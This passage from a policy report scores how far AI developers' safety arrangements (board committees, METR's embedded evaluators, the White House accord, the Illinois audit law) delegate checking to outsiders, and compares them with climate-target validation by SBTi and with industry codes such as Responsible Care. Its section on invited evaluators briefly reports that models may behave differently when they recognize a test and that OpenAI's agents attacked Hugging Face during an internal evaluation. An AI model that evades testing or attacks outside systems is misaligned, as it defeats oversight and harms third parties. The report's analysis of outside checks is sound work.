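| Moderate | An outsider chooses what to examine and publishes its own conclusions, but the company can end its access | An outsider gives a formal reading that the company may reject |
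| High | An outsider has access that the company cannot withdraw, and publishes or reports to an authority | An outsider's reading binds the company |

The fact-finding score should drop by one step if the outside body depends on the company for much of its income or does other significant business with it. A fee alone should not lower the score, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. Each score applies only to the provisions that the outside body covers, so an evaluator who checks biological risks does not raise the score of a promise about protecting model weights.

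### Safety committees and boards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal, so it fails the first question.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is harder to place because it can overrule management, but its control over managers is not delegation to a third party. A board is the company's own highest authority, much as an assembly of member states is part of an international organization, and directors owe their duties to the organization they serve. When Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, she recorded that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. No outside evaluator has comparable power over the company.

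Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and whose main power is to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust is closer to a third party than a board committee is, but it does not settle what a clause in the safety policy means.

These internal checks may do more for safety than a weak outside review. A delegation score of "none" means only that the company makes the decision itself.

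### Evaluators who come by invitation

For several years, companies have invited outsiders to test models or review documents. In 2026 METR reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was acceptably low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on unpublished evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also said it would publish again if later changes to the report materially affected its opinions.

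METR published its own conclusions, which scores higher than a private briefing. But the review covered one section of one report and relied on documents Anthropic supplied, so it scores low on fact-finding.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late, because the model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone does not reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo evaluates AI models for a living and would gain from wider access, but it gives a strong example. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, long before any final check for release.

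On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their evidence and conclusions instead.

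This arrangement earns a moderate score for fact-finding. METR can investigate for itself and publish, but no law requires Anthropic to continue the access. METR's capacity is also limited. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that a team of six could audit a frontier laboratory and predicted that it would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. A scorer should therefore record the team's size as well as its access.

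Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits poorly with the spirit of that rule. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to keep its partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Under the scoring rule above, Accenture's fact-finding score drops from moderate to low. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money,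 which would avoid the problem.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The agreements score low on delegation if OpenAI sets the limits of each investigation, and moderate only if the assessors can choose what to examine and can publish without OpenAI's approval.

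Evaluators also learn more when employees feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, an agreement gives evaluators better access if it specifies which conversations are protected.

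### Auditors required by accord or by law

In the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is a commitment, but it delegates nothing until a company appoints someone. Even then, the word "partner" does not settle what the outsider may see or decide, and CNBC reported that funding, access and lines of reporting were still undecided. A scorer should therefore rate the accord itself "none" for delegation and score each agreement that a company signs under it.

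A statute can create an outside check that the company cannot cancel. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to undergo one. The duty to accept an audit will be firmer than any pledge, but the same six questions apply. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If the public sees only a summary, outsiders will learn less than they do from METR's published reviews.

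Two California bills from 2025 dealt more directly with the market for auditors. AB 1405, as debated that year, would have required people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. It did not itself require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. In Bradley and Kelley's terms this is close to redelegation, since the legislature would empower the attorney general, who would in turn empower a private body. A certifier would also decide whether a developer's conduct met a standard, which goes beyond gathering facts.

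A bill gives nobody authority, so a scorer should count a measure that delegates authority only once it is in force. The scorer should use the enacted text, because such bills often change a great deal before they pass.

### Finding facts and deciding what they mean

Bradley and Kelley observe that some monitoring bodies may only collect and distribute information, while others may declare whether a state has complied. The embedded evaluators announced so far are of the first kind. They assess risk, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator's reading of its safety policy will prevail over its own.

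| Arrangement, December 2026 | Fact-finding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None | None |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | None | None |
| METR's review of one Anthropic risk report | Low | None |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Moderate | None |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Low | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Low or moderate | None |
| White House accord, before a company appoints an auditor | None | None |
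| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Up to high | Up to moderate |

The Illinois scores are upper limits because they depend on how much access auditors get and what they must report. An auditor who certifies that a developer followed its framework has to interpret the framework to some extent, and a court could still disagree with the auditor.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the two columns should stay separate. An embedded evaluator could have told the public how well the model worked alone over long periods, which OpenAI said it could not robustly test. But the Midas Project and OpenAI also disagreed about whether the framework made that ability relevant, and better evidence about the model would not have settled what the framework's sentence meant.

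In the Djibouti case, by contrast, the International Court of Justice could bind both states but had to rely on France's account of a file it never saw. Delegating interpretation strengthens a commitment less when the interpreter cannot check the facts.

At present, the outsiders who interpret an American developer's framework are mainly public authorities, such as a California court hearing a suit under SB 53, and they usually do so after the model is in use. A developer could change this by adding one clause that lets a named outsider publish an opinion on whether a threshold or safeguard rule applies. The outsider would publish it before release and within a fixed number of days, and the developer would promise to answer in writing if it disagreed. The developer would still make the final decision, but its interpretation score would rise from none to moderate.

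## Outside validation of corporate climate targets

AI developers still decide for themselves what their safety frameworks require before a release, but many companies let an outsider judge part of their voluntary climate promises. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity, publishes criteria for corporate targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and its subsidiary, SBTi Services, checks whether companies' targets meet them. More than 11,000 companies have set targets this way, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

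The criteria sort a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company itself releases, for example from its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, heat, steam and cooling the company buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products.

### From commitment to removal

Under the policy that SBTi introduced on 31 January 2023, a company that commits to setting a target has 24 months to do so. SBTi used to delete companies that missed the deadline from its public dashboard, but it now marks them "Commitment Removed" (SBTi, *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period*, 2023). These companies may still submit a target later. According to SBTi's *What's in a commitment?*, the change is meant to discourage companies from committing if they do not intend to follow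 through.

After a company submits a target, reviewers at SBTi Services compare it with the published criteria. They use a public checklist, though SBTi Services' *SBTi Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024) states that the list is not exhaustive.

Some of the checking is arithmetic. One option for scope 3 is to cut emissions in a straight line to about 10 percent of their current level by 2050. A company whose value chain emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025 would have to cut 90,000 tonnes in 25 years, or 3,600 a year, so its target for 2030 would be 82,000 tonnes. Anyone with the same starting figure gets the same answer, so this part of the criteria is at the top of the precision scale.

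SBTi published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in June 2026, but companies cannot submit targets under it until early 2027. They may keep using version 1.3.1 until 31 January 2028.

| Step | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a near-term target | 5 to 10 years | 5 years |
| Outside check of the target | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assurance of the emissions data | Not required | Required for larger companies |
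| Periodic review | At least every five years | A new target for each five-year cycle |
| Outside assessment when the target ends | None | Yes |

SBTi's Category A covers companies with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees, as well as many medium-sized companies in rich countries.

After validation, a company must publish the target, its base year and what it leaves out. Under version 2.0 it must also agree to let SBTi display the target on the dashboard within six months. After that, SBTi (2026) requires annual progress reports with a separate figure for each target.

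### What the validator decides

SBTi Services decides whether a target meets the criteria. Under version 1.3.1, no outsider has to check whether the company later meets the target. Emma Watson, SBTi's head of corporate standards, describes version 2.0 as a move from validating ambition to recognizing "company-reported progress" (Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*).

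Validation relies on company-reported emissions data, which is an important limit. SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026) states that neither SBTi nor any validation body it recognizes independently verifies these data. Each Category A company hires an outside firm to give at least limited assurance, meaning the firm reports whether anything it saw suggests the figures are wrong. Limited assurance is weaker than an audit of annual accounts. At the end of the five years, a validation body assesses the company's own progress report.

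A company that misses its target can stay in the programme if it reports the gap, explains what held it back and sets a new target. SBTi's *Executive Summary* (2026) says that companies pursue targets "on a best-efforts basis", and that higher emissions at the end of one cycle lead to steeper cuts in the next. In the example above, suppose emissions are still 100,000 tonnes in 2030. The line to 2050 then falls by 4,500 tonnes a year instead of 3,600, but the target for 2035 rises from 64,000 tonnes to 77,500. Even if the company meets every later target, it will have emitted about 16 percent (225,000 tonnes) more by 2050 than it first planned. SBTi intends to set minimum progress criteria for companies that want to validate new targets, but it has not yet published them.

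"Best efforts" also lowers the score for wording. Under the coding rule for modal verbs, a promise only to make an effort scores at most 2, so a target under version 2.0 scores 2 even if the company writes "we will cut". The duty to report progress every year still scores 3.

Version 2.0 gives the outside validator a power that AI frameworks do not, which is to approve exceptions. If no approved method suits the emissions from customers' use of a company's products, such as cars, the company can apply to SBTi for an exception. If SBTi approves it, the company must set a long-term target for those emissions and report them annually. By contrast, OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards apply.

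SBTi checks transition plans much less thoroughly. Version 2.0 requires every company to have a plan for meeting its targets, but SBTi checks only that the plan exists and contains the required elements, and leaves readers to judge its quality.

### Founders, funders and fees

SBTi grew out of a partnership of CDP (which collects companies' environmental data), the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute, the conservation group WWF and the We Mean Business Coalition. It writes the standards, and its subsidiary, SBTi Services, checks the targets. SBTi's *Validation services* describes the subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. But SBTi, a charity, owns all of it, so any surplus from validation ultimately benefits the body that writes the rules.

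A 2024 copy of SBTi's *SME Terms and Conditions* lists a standard fee of $9,500 for validating one type of target and $14,500 for a package of two, with a reduced fee of $1,250 per type for small firms. Because thousands of companies pay, the validator has little reason to favour any one of them, but it does have a reason to prefer criteria that many companies can meet.

In July 2026 SBTi Services also began selling assessments of how ready a company is for version 2.0. They cost $4,200 for corporations and $500 for small and medium-sized firms, according to SBTi Services' *Readiness Assessment Service*. SBTi Services tells a company what it still has to do before submitting a target, and then judges the submission. Accounting rules restrict auditors from checking work on which they have advised because of this kind of conflict of interest. The assessment is non-binding, which reduces the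 conflict but does not remove it.

Grants have been a bigger problem for independence than fees. In 2021 the Bezos Earth Fund, the IKEA Foundation and the Laudes Foundation gave SBTi a total of $37 million (SBTi (2021)). The Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation later supplied 61 percent of its funding in one year, according to Weston's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group*. SBTi's *How we are funded* lists Amazon and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal among past funders, and says that a company's money does not influence decisions about its targets. Even if that is true, a funder could gain more by influencing the criteria, which apply to every company.

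SBTi's *Conflict of interest statement* describes safeguards against this, including separate rules for trustees, technical staff and validators, annual declarations of interests, and coordinators who can remove someone from a decision.

For *Governing Climate Credibility*, an Oxford team (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed SBTi and four other standard-setters between October 2025 and June 2026. All five had clear systems for managing conflicts of interest and kept fundraising structurally separate from technical work. However, they mostly lacked formal ways of evaluating their boards, and outsiders often could not trace how evidence and consultation responses had led to a decision. The IKEA Foundation, SBTi's core funder, paid for the review and advised the team. The findings are not obviously lenient, but the arrangement shows how few funders the field has.

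### The removals of March 2024

In March 2024 SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies that had missed their deadlines, including Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. The news outlet Trellis later found that only 17 of them, about 7 percent, had since had a net-zero target validated (Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*).

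SBTi enforced its rule against some of the world's largest companies, which most voluntary programmes have not done. But the rule was easy to apply, because a deadline needs no interpretation. The removals are therefore little evidence of whether SBTi would be as firm in a disputed case that required judgement. The penalty also had a limited effect. In the follow-up, most of the companies had carried on without a validated net-zero target, and some had adopted other guidelines.

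When SBTi removed the meat producer JBS from its commitment register, JBS objected that SBTi's changed requirements and draft methods had "fundamentally altered the previous understandings" between them (Just Food's *JBS struck off SBTi climate commitment register*). Two weeks earlier, New York's attorney general had sued JBS's American arm, alleging that its environmental claims, including a pledge to reach net zero by 2040, misled consumers. The usual problem with AI frameworks is that the company can rewrite the rules that bind it, but SBTi can rewrite the rules after a company has committed, and the company's only remedy is to leave.

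### The dispute over carbon credits

On 9 April 2024 SBTi's trustees announced that companies would be able to use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, against their scope 3 emissions. A carbon credit represents a tonne of emissions that someone else has avoided or removed. Credits are often cheaper than changing a supply chain, so the announcement mattered to thousands of companies. Staff protested that the trustees had bypassed the technical process. They called for the withdrawal of the statement and the resignation of the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees who had supported it. Three days after the announcement, the trustees said that the existing standards had not changed and that any revision would follow the normal procedure.

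SBTi's rules for developing standards separate technical work from formal adoption. The trustees can reject a draft or send it back to the technical staff and the Technical Council, a body of experts. In April 2024 the trustees announced the result before there was a draft to consider.

Amaral left at the end of July 2024, citing personal reasons. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Bezos Earth Fund had stopped supporting SBTi after staff complained about the fund's influence. It added that observers saw the decision as a response to President Trump's climate policy (Energy Connects' *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* (2025)). The fund had an interest in the dispute because it had helped launch a carbon credit scheme, the Energy Transition Accelerator, in 2022.

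Version 2.0 followed the normal order. SBTi held two public consultations, the Technical Council approved the text on 8 May 2026, and the trustees adopted it on 21 May (SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026)). The staff kept the main rule on carbon credits, so companies still may not use them in place of cutting their own emissions. But companies gained flexibility. When direct cuts are not feasible, they may use some other certificates and action elsewhere in their sector, though they must report these separately and may not describe them as reductions in their own emissions.

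The episode shows that a delegate can be divided internally over who decides. A scorer who recorded only that SBTi is outside the company would miss possible conflicts among its trustees, technical experts and funders.

### Whether validated targets cut emissions

Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with validated targets. A renewable energy certificate is tradable proof that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. A company can buy certificates separately from its power and report that power as free of emissions. Earlier research had found that such purchases rarely lead to new wind or solar plants.

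The companies had reported cutting their scope 2 emissions by about 31 percent between 2015 and 2019. Excluding the certificates, the cut was about 10 percent. That was too slow for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and only just fast enough for the weaker goal of staying well below 2°C. Bjørn and colleagues estimated that if the trend continued, 42 percent of the scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not actually happen. SBTi had applied its criteria, but the accounting rules behind them allowed companies to count cuts that were largely not real reductions in emissions.

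Version 2.0 closes part of this gap. A company that sets a scope 2 emissions target must now use the average emissions of the grids it draws on, so certificates no longer count toward it. But the company can instead set a target for its share of low-carbon electricity and meet it with certificates from the same electricity system and from plants no more than about 15 years old. Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, criticized SBTi for dropping a draft rule that would have made large users match their consumption with clean power hour by hour. The final text makes this optional, although large users must report how much they match.

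In the 2025 *Nature Climate Change* paper *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu studied what happens when corporate targets expire. They followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The sample was not limited to targets that SBTi had validated.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
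| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Only three of the 88 failures received media coverage. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, media coverage or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved coverage and ratings. The 61 percent may also overstate the companies' efforts, since the pandemic reduced emissions in 2020 regardless of their promises. The lack of reaction to failures supports the new assessment at the end of each cycle, which would make it harder for a target to lapse unnoticed. Nobody can test that yet, because the first five-year cycles under version 2.0 will not end until the 2030s.

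Neither study shows whether validation makes a company cut emissions more than it otherwise would have. SBTi reports that 86 percent of the companies it surveyed saw a positive effect on their pace of decarbonization, but the survey asked companies about their own decisions and had no comparison group. Companies that expect their emissions to fall may be the most willing to submit a target. Downs and colleagues described the same problem for treaties. A good test would compare validated companies with similar unvalidated ones that had the same emissions trend beforehand.

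Validation also hides differences between the companies that pass. Hans and Mooldijk, of the NewClimate Institute, note that the fast-fashion company Shein received the same 1.5°C validation as H&M, although they judge that the two companies' climate strategies differ greatly in integrity. They see a high risk of similar outcomes under version 2.0, which gives companies much flexibility in setting targets.

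### SBTi on the delegation scales

On the 2000 list for making and implementing rules, SBTi's criteria resemble coordination standards (level 5), because companies follow them without legal compulsion. Its dashboard is a form of monitoring and publicity (level 4). The list for settling disputes fits less well, because SBTi applies its own criteria rather than deciding disputes between two parties.

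The separate scores for fact-finding and interpretation are more informative, provided that the scorer applies them to each question in turn.

| Question | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0, larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Are the emissions figures right? | Fact-finding: low | Low, or moderate if the assurance firm's own statement is public |
| Does the target meet the criteria? | Interpretation: high | High |
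| Has the company met the target? | Interpretation: none | Moderate |
| Is the progress enough to stay in the programme? | Interpretation: none | None until SBTi publishes its minimum progress criteria |

The second row scores high because a company cannot describe a target as validated if SBTi disagrees, though it can still announce the same target without the label. A single score for the whole programme would give companies credit for outside judgement on whether they keep their promises, even though SBTi's firmest powers apply only to how they word them.

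### What would carry over to AI safety policies

A public register with a deadline would carry over most easily, because it doesn't require measuring risk. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A register using SBTi's 24-month rule would have marked any that still had none in May 2026.

An outside body could also check the text of a framework against published criteria, such as whether it specifies its tests, the result that triggers safeguards and who decides to halt a release. SBTi's rule on exclusions would also be useful. Version 2.0 lets companies leave some scope 3 emissions out of a target, but they must publish the amount, the reason and what they plan to do about it. A similar rule for AI developers would have made xAI state in its framework that its limit on lying did not cover coding models, instead of announcing this when it released one.

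SBTi's calculations have no equivalent in AI safety. Tonnes of carbon dioxide add up across companies, and climate scientists can estimate how many more the world can emit before warming passes a given level. A standard-setter can use that total to set an emissions path for each company. Nobody has a comparable total for the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons, and developers use different tests. A validator could confirm that a threshold is clear, but it would need expert judgement to decide whether the threshold is safe enough, and developers could dispute that more easily than a calculation.

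Failures also have different consequences for climate and AI. If one company misses its climate target, the extra warming is tiny and other companies' cuts can partly make up for it. A single release of a dangerous AI model could cause the whole harm, and meeting later targets would not undo it. An assessment every five years, after the fact, would be too late for AI, so an outside assessor would have to give its opinion before each release.

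A validator for AI would also have far fewer clients. SBTi can spread its costs over thousands of companies, while only twenty signed the Seoul commitments. If those companies paid the validator directly, losing one large developer could damage its budget, so it would have a reason to keep each of them happy. Philanthropic grants would avoid that dependence, but they can make a validator dependent on its funders instead, as happened when SBTi had two dominant funders.

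## How corporate codes and private regulation have been scored

Business scholars were rating companies' voluntary promises long before SBTi began checking climate targets. Few of the texts they studied had legal force, so their schemes mostly cover exact wording, monitoring and penalties, with little on legal status.

### The 1999 study of 132 codes

In 1999 Ans Kolk, Rob van Tulder and Carlijn Welters rated 132 codes of conduct for multinational companies. Companies had written 84 of them, business groups such as trade associations 24, social interest groups such as the Clean Clothes Campaign 13, and international organizations 11. The researchers estimated each code's "compliance likelihood", the probability that companies would do what it said, based on how specific it was and on its provisions for checking compliance and punishing violations.

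| Criterion | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Issues | How many of five social, five environmental and five general topics the code mentions |
| Focus | Which organizations and countries it covers, and whether its wording is general or specific |
| Measurability | The share of issues with a number, any deadlines, and any reference to national or international standards |
| Monitoring | How clearly the code describes the process, and who carries it out |
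| Sanctions | None, mild (such as a warning) or severe (a threat to end business), for the company and for its business partners |
| Financial commitment | The fee or investment that the code requires |

The scale for who monitors starts with the company itself, moves through its trade association, professionals it pays, a mixed group and independent campaigners, and ends with legal authorities.

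| Share of codes that | Companies | Business groups | Social interest groups | International organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use specific wording throughout | 11% | 8% | 54% | 45% |
| Describe monitoring clearly | 24% | 8% | 46% | 27% |
| Leave monitoring to the company | 58% | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Name no monitor | 32% | 75% | 38% | 36% |
| Threaten the company with severe sanctions | 16% | 0% | 15% | 9% |

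Business groups wrote the weakest codes. Kolk and her colleagues thought this was because an association wants many members to sign, so it settles for wording that nobody objects to. Companies wrote stronger ones, but only two of the 84 gave monitoring to outside professionals.

"Compliance likelihood" is a prediction from the text, because the researchers never checked whether companies complied. The groups are small enough that one code moves the figure for international organizations by nine points. The list of codes includes the World Federation of the Sporting Goods Industry in that group, although the article elsewhere calls it a business group. The company sample consists mostly of very large firms that already had a code, plus a few pioneers such as the Body Shop, so it probably makes companies in general look better than they are.

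### Codes in the sporting goods industry

Van Tulder and Kolk applied the scheme to sporting goods in 2001. The industry's codes developed quickly in the 1990s because campaigners were publicizing conditions in its suppliers' factories. Levi Strauss, the clothing company, adopted a code for its suppliers in 1992. Nike followed that year, and Reebok then adopted an almost identical text. The American athletic footwear association published vaguer guidelines in 1993, and the world federation's 1997 model code set only diluted minimum standards.

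The stricter codes involved people from outside the industry. In 1996 FIFA, which governs football and is a large buyer of football equipment, agreed a labour code with international trade unions. The code described compliance in detail, made FIFA the monitor and included severe sanctions. The next year a group of companies and campaigners convened by the Clinton administration produced a code with independent monitors and penalties for suppliers.

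Kolk and van Tulder (2005), in *Setting new global rules?*, reviewed later research. European companies tended to have clearer and more specific monitoring than American ones, and Japanese companies were the least inclined to adopt codes at all. They also cited an International Labour Organization study, based on 329 interviews with managers, workers and others, which found that sports footwear companies were ahead of clothing companies and retailers in putting codes into practice. This gives the 1999 scheme some support, because the industry with some of the most developed codes was also the most advanced in using them. But footwear companies had also drastically cut their number of suppliers, and a company with a few dozen suppliers can watch them more closely than a retailer with thousands.

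### Prescriptive rules and demanding rules

Researchers studying forest certification had two rival codes for the same activity. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and the American paper and forest industry founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative friendlier to companies. Together the two cover about a third of commercially harvested timberland in the United States. Scholars disagreed about whether this competition raised or lowered standards.

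Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a rule strict. They separated three:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Scope | Does the standard address the issue at all? |
| Prescriptiveness | Does it set a mandatory requirement, or only use general language? |
| Policy settings | How much does the requirement demand? |

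They then compared the American FSC standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The two programmes had similar scope, which hardly changed, although both began to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC did so faster, so the gap between them grew. Counting only the topics covered would have missed these changes in prescriptiveness.

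The rules on Indigenous peoples show why prescriptiveness and policy settings need separate scores. FSC required forest managers to uphold Indigenous rights, obtain free, prior and informed consent, and protect significant sites. SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights. Anyone can check whether a written policy exists, so SFI's rule is quite precise, but a manager can satisfy it with little work.

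Judge-Lord and colleagues did not add the policy settings into a total, because most of them could only be compared qualitatively. They found that the requirements FSC added were more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of those SFI added may have benefited them. This comes close to measuring depth, but the study had no baseline for what landowners already did. It also left out auditing and enforcement. Its scores cover standards up to 2016, and FSC (2026) has since approved a new one for the United States.

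Prescriptiveness still mixes obligation and precision, which a scorer should separate. "Owners should leave 50 metres of trees beside streams" is exact but only a recommendation, while "Owners shall leave adequate trees beside streams" is mandatory but vague. Both could get the same middling grade for prescriptiveness, although the first lacks a binding verb and the second lacks a number.

### Four questions about climate initiatives

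Katharina Michaelowa and Axel Michaelowa (2017) used a much shorter list. They studied 109 transnational climate initiatives, in which companies, cities, governments and campaign groups cooperate across borders. Because an initiative's effect on emissions is hard to measure, they asked whether its design made an effect plausible. They checked whether it had a target for cutting emissions, an incentive for participants to cut them, a defined baseline, and a procedure for monitoring, reporting and verification.

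About half of the initiatives met none of the four criteria, and fewer than 15 percent met three or more. Many existed mainly for networking, so those that scored zero may still have done what they set out to do, but nobody could later tell whether they had reduced emissions.

Two people should rarely disagree about four yes-or-no questions, but the answers omit details such as the size of a target, so 2 percent counts the same as 50 percent. The baseline question is still useful because few other schemes include it, although an initiative can choose a flattering baseline, as governments can under the Paris Agreement.

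### How the schemes fit the three dimensions

None of the three schemes follows the categories of 2000 exactly.

| Scheme | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolk and van Tulder | Sanctions, loosely | Specific wording, numbers, deadlines | Who monitors | Topics covered, money committed |
| Judge-Lord and colleagues | Whether a requirement is mandatory | Whether it sets a threshold | Not scored | Scope, and how much a rule demands |
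| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | Incentives, loosely | Target, baseline | Verification, if an outsider does it | None |

Of the three dimensions, obligation is the hardest to apply to corporate codes and private regulation. Abbott and colleagues defined it by legal status, on which most of these texts would score near the bottom, so the business scholars looked instead at what happens to a company that breaks the code. Penalties differ from obligations, since a customer can punish a supplier that has promised nothing. But when a code has no legal force of its own, a scorer needs to know what else would make the company comply.

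### Contract, membership and certification

According to Scott's *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, how a private rule can be enforced depends closely on its legal basis. The table lists his main cases and adds a level for each from the six-step obligation scale.

| Where the rule stands | Who can act on a breach | Strongest usual sanction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract with a buyer | The buyer | Rejecting the goods or ending the contract | 4 to 6 |
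| A trade association's rules | The association | Expulsion | 4 |
| A certification scheme | The certifier | Loss of the certificate and label | 4 |
| The company's own code | The company, as an employer | Dismissing an employee | 1 or 2 |

The first three rows involve ordinary legal agreements, so a voluntary code can become binding once a company signs up to it. Association members and certificate holders are at level 4 because they can leave, much as a state can withdraw from an arms control treaty. A supply contract is at level 6 only if neither side can change or end it alone.

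The level doesn't show the consequences of leaving, which vary enormously. If a diamond trader ignores an arbitration ruling, trading halls around the world can display the decision and the trader's photograph, and few traders can withstand that. A small farm that sells to one supermarket chain has little choice about the chain's standards. But Scott points out that some associations depend on their members more than their members depend on them, and these associations are unlikely to enforce their rules rigorously. A scorer should therefore note what a company would lose by leaving.

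Cashore explains in *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* that, in certification systems, companies whose practices pass an audit may put a label on their products. Under the FSC-US (2018) standard, auditors issue a minor request for correction for a breach of a single indicator and a major one for a breach of a broader criterion, so they can respond to a small fault without threatening the whole certificate. But certification depends on the value of the label, and if no buyer asks for certified timber, the owner can give up the certificate.

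### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, one of the business codes in the 1999 sample, later added outside certification. The programme can therefore be compared when it had little delegation and after it had more.

The American chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy. Members of the American association had to adopt the programme's codes of management practice. According to Prakash (2000), the association developed, monitored and enforced the rules. It was separate from each company but answered to all of them together.

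*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses how a self-regulation programme can attract the wrong members. A polluting company gains the most from the other members' good reputation, and after joining it may do little while they bear the costs.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which American plants report their releases of listed chemicals. Members were improving their relative environmental performance more slowly than the other companies, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The whole industry was getting cleaner at the time, which Lenox attributed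 mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind its competitors.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar result with different methods. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. Members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions.

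In a companion study, the same two economists found that the programme had reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by 69 percent. One explanation is that companies have a stronger reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. A serious accident harms the reputation of every chemical company, while few people notice a slow decline in a neighbouring plant's emissions. Barnett and King found evidence that accidents harm other companies in the industry. This harm rose after a major crisis in the industry and fell after the companies formed their self-regulatory body.

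### Responsible Care with outside certification

In 2002 an industry representative responded to critics by telling a student newspaper that a modernized management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Compulsory certification of members' management systems by outside auditors began in 2005.

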